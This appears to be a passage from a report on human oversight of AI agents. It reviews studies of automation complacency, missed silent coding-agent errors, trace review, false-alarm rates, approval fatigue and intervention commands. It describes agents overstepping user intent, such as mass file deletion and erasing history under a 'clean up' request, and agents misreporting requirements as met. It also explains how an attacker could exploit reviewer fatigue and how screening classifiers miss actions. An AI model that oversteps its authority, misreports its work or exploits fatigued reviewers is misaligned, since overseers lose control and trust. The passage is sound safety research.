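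*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on an early version with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and the routine caught 14 of them at high reliability and 9 at low. When it caught one, a red light came on. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the only sign of trouble was a pointer that had moved off the middle of its gauge. Participants had ten seconds to respond before the program reset the gauge. Those whose routine varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while the detection rate stayed low for those whose routine was constant. When the routine shut off completely for the last 20 minutes, people used to constant reliability improved but still did not catch up.

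The participants could see the moving pointers. When monitoring was their only task, people in the 1993 study detected malfunctions efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Detection suffered when they had other work to do. A sensible choice to pay less attention to a routine that usually works doesn't fully explain the results. In the early version, people whose routine missed 7 of 16 malfunctions were no better at catching them than people whose routine missed only 2, although they had much more reason to check. The groups were small, so this comparison is weak evidence.

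The experimenters had told participants that the routine was not completely reliable, but the warning was not enough. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid and neglect evidence against it, leads to errors of omission, in which the aid misses a problem and the person does too, and errors of commission, in which the person acts on bad advice. The review found that training and instructions do not prevent this bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. On the shared drive, a second employee who reads the same reassuring summary may therefore add little protection.

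The harm also depends on how much of the task people hand over. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments, published in 2014, ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. A system ranks higher if it does more of the work at a given stage (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying it out) or if it takes on later stages. The researchers then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if performance always improves with more automation and −1 if it always gets worse. With more automation, performance tended to be better while the automation worked (average tau +0.51) and worse when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34).

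Six of the experiments compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also helped choose the action. The averages were +0.68 and −0.90, which suggests that people cope better with a failure if they have been making the choices themselves. However, only two of the six measured how people performed by hand after a failure, so the second average is based on little evidence. Kendall's tau also shows only the direction of a trend, so designers can't use these numbers to predict how much worse people will perform.

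Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 studies, doubt that experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. The meta-analysis is still a reason for caution about AI agents, which often choose and carry out their own actions. If its findings apply to these agents, their users would be among the people least prepared to take over.

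### Silent and visible failures in a coding agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people would find silent failures in an AI agent's work when they had the means to do so. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, faulty code that passed the automatic checks in two, and faulty code that failed the checks in the other two, where a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

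One task involved adding up a gym member's charges and refunds. The faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so if a member paid $50 and got it all back, the code gave a total of $50 instead of zero. A test with a cancelled charge would not have revealed the error, because the code handled cancellations correctly.

Participants fixed the fault in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome, or 39 per cent. The other 43 reviews broke down at different points:

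| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| The participant checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk that had nothing to do with the fault | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the fault but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

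The faulty code was on the screen the whole time, but in 34 of the 43 tasks, participants never produced a result that would have exposed the fault. In another five, they had such a result in front of them but did not understand what it meant. Displaying the test results more prominently might have helped in those five tasks, but in the 34, participants needed to test the code better or read it more closely.

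A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty, but the 11 tasks came from only six people. Even if the tasks were independent, 1 in 11 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 41 per cent. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after one. One success could plausibly be enough to restore people's trust, but this experiment does not establish that.

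After the first of two rounds of tasks, the researchers showed participants how they had done. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of these checks exposed the fault, and they were better at recognising what the results meant. Practice may account for some of the gain.

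If people miss most silent errors, they may also fail to notice that an agent has become less reliable. Tan and colleagues describe this problem for operators who have to infer a drop in reliability from sparse and partly random errors while they carry on working. Suppose an agent does 20 tasks a day and its error rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent. If its user notices 39 per cent of errors, the chance of noticing none on a given day is

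(1 − 0.05 × 0.39)²⁰ ≈ 0.67

On two days out of three, the user would see nothing wrong with the worse agent.

### Why activity and confidence are poor measures of oversight

An organisation may learn little about whether its staff are supervising AI agents properly by asking how confident they are. In the coding experiment, 34 of the 43 misses (79 per cent) came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, the average rating was 4.30 when participants fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they did not. Even for the hardest defect, which only 1 person in 12 fixed, the average was 4.08. Average confidence hardly changed after participants saw their first-round results.

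Confidence depends on the evidence a person has seen, so a silent failure does not lower it. People can also misjudge how they would respond to a warning. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although they insisted in an interview that they would not.

Counting what people do is not much better. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the required one. But a check is useful only if its result would be different when the work is wrong. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

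odds of a fault after a pass = odds before × P(pass if faulty) / P(pass if correct)

Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the billing code ignores refunds. If the supplied example contains no refund, both correct and faulty code will pass, so the chance of a fault stays at 1 in 10 however many times someone runs it. Faulty code can't pass a test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund, so a single pass rules out this fault. Someone who measured oversight by counting tests would still rate 20 runs of the first test above one run of the second.

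Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or to write the tests. This can work if the user understands what the tests cover. But an agent that has misunderstood how to handle refunds may write tests that contain the same mistake.

Fewer keystrokes can even be a sign of closer attention. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62 per cent of the task without typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who did not. They may have been reading or thinking, which an activity log would record as idleness. They also spent longer on the task, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Some of the extra time probably went on repairing the fault after they found it, so the difference doesn't show that a longer review would have caught more.

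The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses, which bears on the eye-tracking proposal that Bainbridge mentioned. General measures of eye movement did not reliably separate successful reviews from unsuccessful ones. Across all participants, people who fixed the defect rested their gaze on fewer points a minute, but the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other showed the opposite pattern. Heart and breathing measurements did not help either. An eye tracker could still show whether someone looked at a warning, but not whether they understood it.

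People's ratings of their own thoroughness were much more informative when Dissanayake and colleagues compared each person's ratings with one another than when they compared different people. The same 16 people rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they fixed than for the one they didn't. But someone who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than others. It is therefore worth taking seriously a supervisor who reports checking less carefully than usual, but a manager can't use such ratings to rank staff.

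The most direct measure is the share of known errors that people catch. An organisation can plant harmless errors in an agent's work and count how many its staff find. It would need to plant a fair number, because someone who catches 4 out of 10 could plausibly have a true catch rate from 12 to 74 per cent. The errors should also vary in kind, because the catch rate in the coding experiment ranged from 8 per cent for one defect to 75 per cent for another.

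More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so it apparently doesn't substitute for knowing the subject of the agent's work.

### Three studies of how people read an agent's trace

A programmer can run an agent's code to see what it does, but for many other tasks the user relies on the trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The interface, Magentic-UI, shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

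In the first study, participants used this long trace while running three tasks at once. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the trace that the cart held three items and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

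Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing something. Another noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway, so better visibility would not have helped this person.

The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a few sentences, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants had to decide whether each answer was correct and could still open the full trace.

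| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

The specification had the best results but also took the longest. Each summary came with its own set of tasks, so easier tasks may account for some of the difference.

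For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark marked those with missing evidence, and a red cross marked those the evidence contradicted. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, using this interface for four and the ordinary trace for the other four.

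Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. The study was too small to be sure of this improvement, since the 95 per cent confidence interval includes no effect. Overall accuracy rose from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgements were on right answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary trace.

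Confidence changed more. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary trace and 4.8 with the new interface. The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers created the marks by hand to match the agent's trace, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the interface showed a tick that looked like an independent check.

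### Why a reasonable process misleads

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". People gave this reason most often when they trusted a wrong answer. The flowchart, which emphasizes the process most, had the lowest rate of error detection.

The aquarium task shows how a good plan can lead to a wrong answer. The agent has to find the prices of passes and daily tickets, multiply the daily cost by four visits, and subtract. Suppose that passes for the family cost $250, tickets for the two adults cost $40 each, and the younger child gets in free. If the agent guesses that a ticket for the older child costs $25, four visits come to $420 and the passes save $170. If the ticket really costs $15, four visits come to $380 and the saving is $130. The guess makes the answer $40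 too high, even though the plan and the arithmetic are correct.

A sensible plan is weak evidence that an agent did the task correctly, because the agent can produce one and still make mistakes carrying it out. If an agent gets each step of a ten-step plan right 97 per cent of the time, the chance that it gets all ten right is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 per cent. A reader who checks only the plan would also accept the 26 per cent of runs that contain an error. Participants in the third study often checked the parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

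Removing the process would not solve the problem. Some participants felt lost when they saw only requirements and assumptions, and they went back to the full trace more often with the specification than with the other summaries. Seeing the process can also help people spot a missing step. One participant found an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a review mentioned that the reviewer had a child. The process is less useful for spotting a step that the agent did badly.

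### From finished work to work in progress

The coding experiment and the last two trace studies asked people to review finished work, so nothing got worse while they reviewed it. On the shared drive, the first deletions become permanent after ten minutes. Participants in the coding experiment who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task. That average includes instructing the agent and repairing the code, so it isn't an estimate of response time, but it does show that careful review can use up all the time available to intervene.

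It is hard to say whether people at work would do better or worse. Most participants were new to the interfaces. Those in the coding experiment had only two short practice problems, and nobody in the first trace study had used Magentic-UI before. With more experience, participants might have caught more errors. Some also said they would check more carefully if the stakes were higher.

On the other hand, errors were unusually common. Four of the six coding tasks contained a fault, half the answers in the third trace study were wrong, and one programmer began to suspect a trap. People whose agent is nearly always right have less reason to be suspicious. They also have other work to do, as participants did when complacency appeared in the flight simulation. The agents in the last two trace studies ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. Because better agents make fewer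 errors, their users get fewer reminders to check.

The detection rates from these studies are therefore poor predictions for any particular workplace. The finding that people can be active and confident while missing an error is more reliable, because it appeared across different tasks and ways of presenting the work.

### Designs that make errors easier to notice

The most promising remedy is to make silent failures visible. A developer can write a test for each requirement, including one with a charge and an equal refund, so that faulty billing code fails. The display should also state what the tests leave out, as in "Passed: 3 of 5 requirements tested, refunds not tested," so that the user knows where to look. A user who sees only "Passed" may think there is nothing left to check. On the shared drive, a separate program could compare deleted files with the drive's access records and report,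 "The agent has deleted 14 files that Accounts opened this month."

An interface should show requirements and assumptions beside the result, because many people look at the result first and open the trace only if something looks wrong. A user may simply accept "You save $170", but adding "if a youth ticket costs $25 (estimate: price not found)" shows them what to check. The interface should show green ticks only for requirements that something other than the agent has confirmed. It should also distinguish missing evidence from evidence against the result, as the third trace study's interface did. The ledger study also suggested that people judge an action better when they can see its combined effect beside the original restriction.

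Checking also has to be cheap enough to be worth doing. If p is the chance that the work is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss this would prevent and c the cost of the check, then the check pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

Suppose an error would take two hours to repair, 5 per cent of results contain one, and a check finds half of them. A check then saves three minutes on average, so it is worth one minute of a user's time but not five. A link to the exact line or screenshot shortens the check (c), and a suggested test that targets an untested requirement makes the check more likely to find an error (d). But users have to estimate the error rate (p) themselves. If a run of successes leads them to believe that only 1 per cent of results are wrong, the saving they expect falls to 36 seconds, and they may skip even the one-minute check. When an error is irreversible,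 the loss (L) is much larger, and a slow check may be worthwhile even if errors are rare.

These designs need testing with people. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test any remedies, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface made checking easier without helping people catch more errors. Faster checking still has value when harm is under way. If their interface's 41-second saving carried over to the shared drive, an employee already past the ten-minute limit would save 820 more files.

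## Alarms, approval requests and limited attention

Few people can watch an agent's log all day, so the system has to notify them when something needs a decision. It can raise an alarm, which warns the person while the work continues, or make an approval request, which stops the work until the person answers. Someone who gets 200 requests in a day and spends 15 seconds on each loses 50 minutes, plus the time it takes to get back into other work. Frequent notifications can also make people less careful with later ones.

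### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 actions by an AI agent is harmful. A detector flags 95 per cent of the harmful actions, but also 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless actions. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or 1.9 per cent. In general,

P(harmful | alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

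where p is the share of actions that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. A person who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 98 times in 100 and would prevent nothing.

A detector that caught every harmful action would hardly change this, because only 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent would raise the share of real alarms to 16 per cent. When harm is rare, whether alarms are worth reading depends mostly on the false-alarm rate.

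Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a working detector that screens the commands of the company's coding agent in two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, then a slower check reviews the flagged commands, with the model reasoning before it decides. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The table applies these rates to 100,000 actions, again assuming that 1 in 1,000 is harmful.

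| Detector | Harmful actions flagged, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Fast filter alone | 93 | 8,492 | 1.1% |
| Filter and second check | 83 | 400 | 17% |

The second check removes about 8,100 false alarms but misses ten more harmful actions. When a person reviews the alarms, the shorter list is safer if the longer one would lower their catch rate by more than about a ninth. Anthropic reports a miss rate of 17 per cent, but with only 52 cases the true figure could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent.

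### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

In an industrial emergency, many alarms may be real but useless. One fault disturbs other equipment, each disturbance sets off its own alarm, and the alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them. Engineers call this an alarm flood.

An explosion occurred on 24 July 1994 at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. During a disturbance in one of the processing units, a valve failed shut while the control system showed it as open. The operators did not realise they were pumping liquid into a closed vessel, according to Chemical Processing's *Lessons Learned From 1994 Texaco Refinery Explosion*, and the alarm screens kept scrolling. When they finally tried to send the excess to the flare, which burns off unwanted material, the flare system overloaded and a corroded pipe gave way. About 20 tonnes of vapour and liquid escaped and exploded. The accident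 injured 26 people, and rebuilding cost some £48 million, Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* reports.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's safety regulator, investigated the explosion. Its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists too many alarms among the causes because they made the operators' response less effective. Other causes listed were poor maintenance, control screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. With fewer alarms, the operators might have had time to work out why a vessel was filling up when its outlet valve was shown as open, although the valve reading would still have been false.

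During an alarm flood, an operator can fall too far behind to act in time. Suppose an alarm arrives every two seconds and the operator needs six seconds to read one. After ten minutes, 300 alarms have arrived and the operator has read 100. If the operator reads them in order, the next alarm to arrive will wait 20 minutes to be read. If that alarm requires action within 15 minutes, the operator will read it too late, even though it appeared on the screen in time.

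The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Milford Haven incident summary 24 Jul 94* recommends limiting the total number of alarms to what the control-board operator can effectively monitor. For an AI agent, this means grouping related events. If every deletion on the shared drive raised an alarm, the employee would get 1,200 a minute. A single message, "The agent is deleting files in every folder: 1,200 so far", would give the employee the information they need, and only the count would have to change.

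### Approval requests and approval fatigue

Asking for approval is an attractive safeguard because the agent does nothing until the person answers. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found this safeguard in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*.

The weakness of approval requests is approval fatigue, where people scrutinise requests less as they accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reader would approve the same share if only 3 per cent of requests were bad.

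A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see whether people refuse it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks with its agent. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Anthropic's automatic screening blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of the planted commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

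Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and some of it may reflect which testers had received 50 requests by then. The testers were also working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in automatic screening. Even so, the gap is very large, and the testers added little to what the software caught, stopping six of the 116 commands that the screening let through.

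In real code review, people also approve AI-written changes more often as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed program changes written by AI agents. Their approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their experience than in the first. The date explained little of this rise once the analysis included each reviewer's experience, which suggests that improvements in the agents were not the main cause. The changes did not get smaller, and approval of changes written by people fell over the same period. Habituation would explain this pattern, but so would reviewers learning which tasks to give an agent. The approval rate also doesn't measure whether the approved code contained more faults.

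*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request contained too little information, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

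Zhong and colleagues explain that users turn approval requests off because they would otherwise face hundreds in a session. The reports can't show how often this leads to damage, since people rarely post about sessions in which nothing happened. Problems with user review were also the least common of the three kinds of cause. The AI model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software that carries out its commands contributed to 218. Clearer requests would probably help with the 31 cases, as Hossain and colleagues' experiment with approval screens suggests, but they wouldn't help users who have turned requests off.

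### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

If people tire, a system that asks about more actions could end up less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this possibility in a simulation. An AI model gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score, and the system sends those above a threshold to a reviewer and allows the rest. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests, n, exceeds a capacity C. After that the catch rate, q, falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20 per cent:

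q(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests catches every dangerous action up to request 25, 60 per cent of them at request 45, and 20 per cent from request 65 onwards. If the system sends this reviewer all 125 actions, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones get through. If it sends only the riskiest 64 per cent, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones get through, including those the system allows without review. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, the best share to send is 72 per cent.

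The reason is that each request uses up attention that later ones need. Suppose that one more request would lower the catch rate by δ for each of the k requests still to come, and that a fraction h of those are harmful. If the extra action has a chance p of being harmful, asking about it prevents more harm than it lets through only if

pq > δkh

If q is 60 per cent, δ is two percentage points, and one in ten of the 20 requests still to come is harmful, asking for approval improves the outcome only when p is above 6.7 per cent. Asking about anything less risky makes the outcome worse.

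An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If 88 per cent of routine actions trigger an approval request, the reviewer will have seen 44 requests after 50 harmless actions, and a malicious action that comes next has a 40 per cent chance of being approved. If only 26 per cent do, the reviewer will have seen 13 requests and will still be alert.

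All of these results come from simulations without human reviewers, and more requests can backfire in the model because Turan assumed that reviewers tire in this way. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is especially generous, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session. Their catch rate later fell to 5 per cent, which is proportionally nearly as steep as the simulated fall from 100 to 20 per cent. This makes the simulated pattern more plausible, but it also suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem, because most testers missed the danger before they had much chance to tire.

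### When to ask during a long task

A system also has to choose when to ask. If it waits until the end of a task, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, but if it asks after every step, the person might as well do the work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a way to calculate when to ask. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The participants repeatedly looked at the result, searched the steps from the beginning for the first error, and told the agent how to correct it. The agent then redid everything from that step.

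In simplified form, the expected time for a stretch of n steps with one check at the end is

T(n) = c + Σ pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p) × [md + (n − m + 1)r], summed over m = 1, …, n

where p is the chance that the agent gets a step right and m is the first wrong step. Confirming the result takes time c, inspecting a step takes d, and redoing a step takes r. The formula leaves out the time to explain the correction, because the person has to do this whenever the check takes place.

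One of Zhou and colleagues' tasks was an eight-step online shopping trip. The agent got each step right 87.5 per cent of the time and took 20 seconds to redo one. Suppose confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 seconds, and the agent makes no new mistakes when redoing steps.

| When the person checks | Expected time for checks and repairs |
|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 91 s |
| Every four steps | 74 s |
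| Every two steps | 76 s |
| Every step | 105 s |

Two checks are best here. If the agent got 99 per cent of steps right, a single check at the end would take 19 seconds on average and two checks would take 25, so one check would be better. Zhou and colleagues' full model also allows for new mistakes during repairs and gives each step its own success rate. It works backwards from the last step to find the best places to check.

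They then tested the model's schedule with 48 people and simulated agents. Tasks took 229 seconds on average, compared with 265 when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5 per cent. The saving was about 29 per cent when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle. With late errors, the extra checks made the task 4.5 per cent slower. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks. But six of their seven trials contained an error, and the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people would respond to frequent checks over a week.

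The model also accounts only for time, not for whether an action can be undone. A check after step four comes too late if step three permanently deleted the accounts. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### Do experienced users monitor or stop checking?

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5 per cent of turns among users with about ten sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

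In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users have switched from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This fits a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), in which 69.2 per cent of software practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works.

The other interpretation is that people have largely stopped checking. In the same survey, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. People may be reluctant to admit this, so the true shares could be higher. In Anthropic's later data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

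Experienced users may interrupt more often for reasons other than closer attention. Anthropic notes that they may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. New users also start with settings that require approval, so they can object by refusing a request, while users who have turned requests off can object only by interrupting. The most experienced group is also unusual. Everyone in the data had signed up within about five months, so users who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day, and people who disliked the agent had probably left by then.

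The reasons for interrupting also matter. Anthropic used its AI model to classify 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common reasons:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
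| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3 per cent of turns. These interruptions are real supervision, but many of them probably concern whether the agent is making progress on the task. None of these figures measures the share of harmful actions that users stop.

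The two interpretations are partly compatible, because people can stop reading individual commands and still follow the general direction of the work. Anthropic's users refuse only 3 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents. People who supervise in this way can catch an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but they are much less likely to catch a destructive command that finishes in a few seconds and causes no visible trouble.

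### Plans, screening, rules and questions

The high rejection rate for plans suggests that one remedy is to ask people about the agent's approach before it starts. People then get fewer requests, each request covers more, and no harm has happened yet. If the agent on the shared drive proposed to "delete files that nobody has opened for a year", the employee could object while all 60,000 files were still there. Some rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, though, and the agent can still make mistakes in carrying out a good plan.

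Risk-based screening handles those later mistakes by having software decide which actions to stop. In Anthropic's version, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, while a classifier checks riskier actions, such as most other commands. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer way. The system alerts the person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so most false alarms make the agent try again without interrupting the person.

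Anthropic made automatic screening the default for most individual and small-team users of Claude Code in August 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automatic screening. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. When the classifier fails to stop a dangerous action, it has usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, it may treat a request to "clean up" as permission to erase the history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

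Screening also moves decisions out of the user's sight. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that users often had to choose between frequent requests and an automatic reviewer that offered little transparency or control. Rules that users write themselves might avoid both problems. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The assistant asked one group to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information,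 deleting things and reading private information.

| Method | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Screening by a model | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. It is unclear why they approved more than the other groups. People who chose "never" faced fewer requests, so more of the answers came from permissive people. This can't explain the whole gap, because even with every rule counted, 60 per cent of unrequested actions went ahead, compared with 40 per cent when people decided on each action individually. The difference between rules and model screening is less certain, because it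 was not reliable after correction for multiple tests. Yan also added some participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended.

Choosing "ask" is understandable, since a rule of "never spend money" would also have blocked the airport ride that the user wanted. Narrower rules, such as "never spend more than $50 without asking", would be easier to commit to in advance. Coding-agent users often make the opposite mistake and allow too much. Many of the standing permissions that Anthropic found in Claude Code settings let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

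Fewer false alarms make a request more worth reading, but the person still has to judge it correctly, as Yan's screening group also shows. The model sent people all seven unrequested actions for approval and only three that the task required, so 70 per cent of its alarms were real. Yet people approved nearly half of the unrequested actions. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone did. But 43 per cent of the group let it read private messages that the task did not require.

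An agent can also ask the user questions when it is uncertain. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that it asked more often than people interrupted it. These questions can be a good use of a person's attention because they concern things only the user knows. But they don't help when the agent is confident and wrong. In 68 per cent of Zhong and colleagues' damage reports in which the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

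The remedies therefore work best together. The agent can ask about the goal, the user can approve the plan, and software can screen each step. A system can also replace many small requests with one review at the end if it holds back the agent's changes until the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that does this. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 per cent of the time, as often as before, and interrupted the user less. Such a system still has to ask before an agent reads a password or sends an email, because it cannot hold back those effects for a later review.

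## What the person sends back: corrections, stop commands and undoing

Suppose the employee has noticed the deletions on the shared drive, understood them and decided to act, with three of the ten minutes left. Saving the files now depends on the return channel, which carries commands from the person to the system. "Stop" is the obvious command, but it isn't always the best one, and a system can receive it and continue anyway.

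### Five ways to intervene

| Command | What happens on the shared drive | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent keeps its place and waits | A point where waiting does no harm, and a clear way to resume |
| Redirect | The agent goes on under a corrected instruction, such as "move old files, delete nothing" | An agent that reads and understands the correction before its next harmful step |
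| Stop | The run ends and the drive discards pending deletions | A path that works even when the agent is busy or mistaken, and a safe state to stop in |
| Take over | The employee sorts the files by hand | Skill, up-to-date information and a handover that leaves only one of them acting |
| Undo | The drive restores deleted files | A record of the changes and a copy of the old files that has not expired |

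The agent has to halt before an employee restores files, because an agent that is still running may delete them again. Redirecting saves the most work, but the correction goes to the same model that made the mistake, so an agent that misread "tidy" may also misread "move old files". If time is short, pausing the agent before redirecting it is safer.

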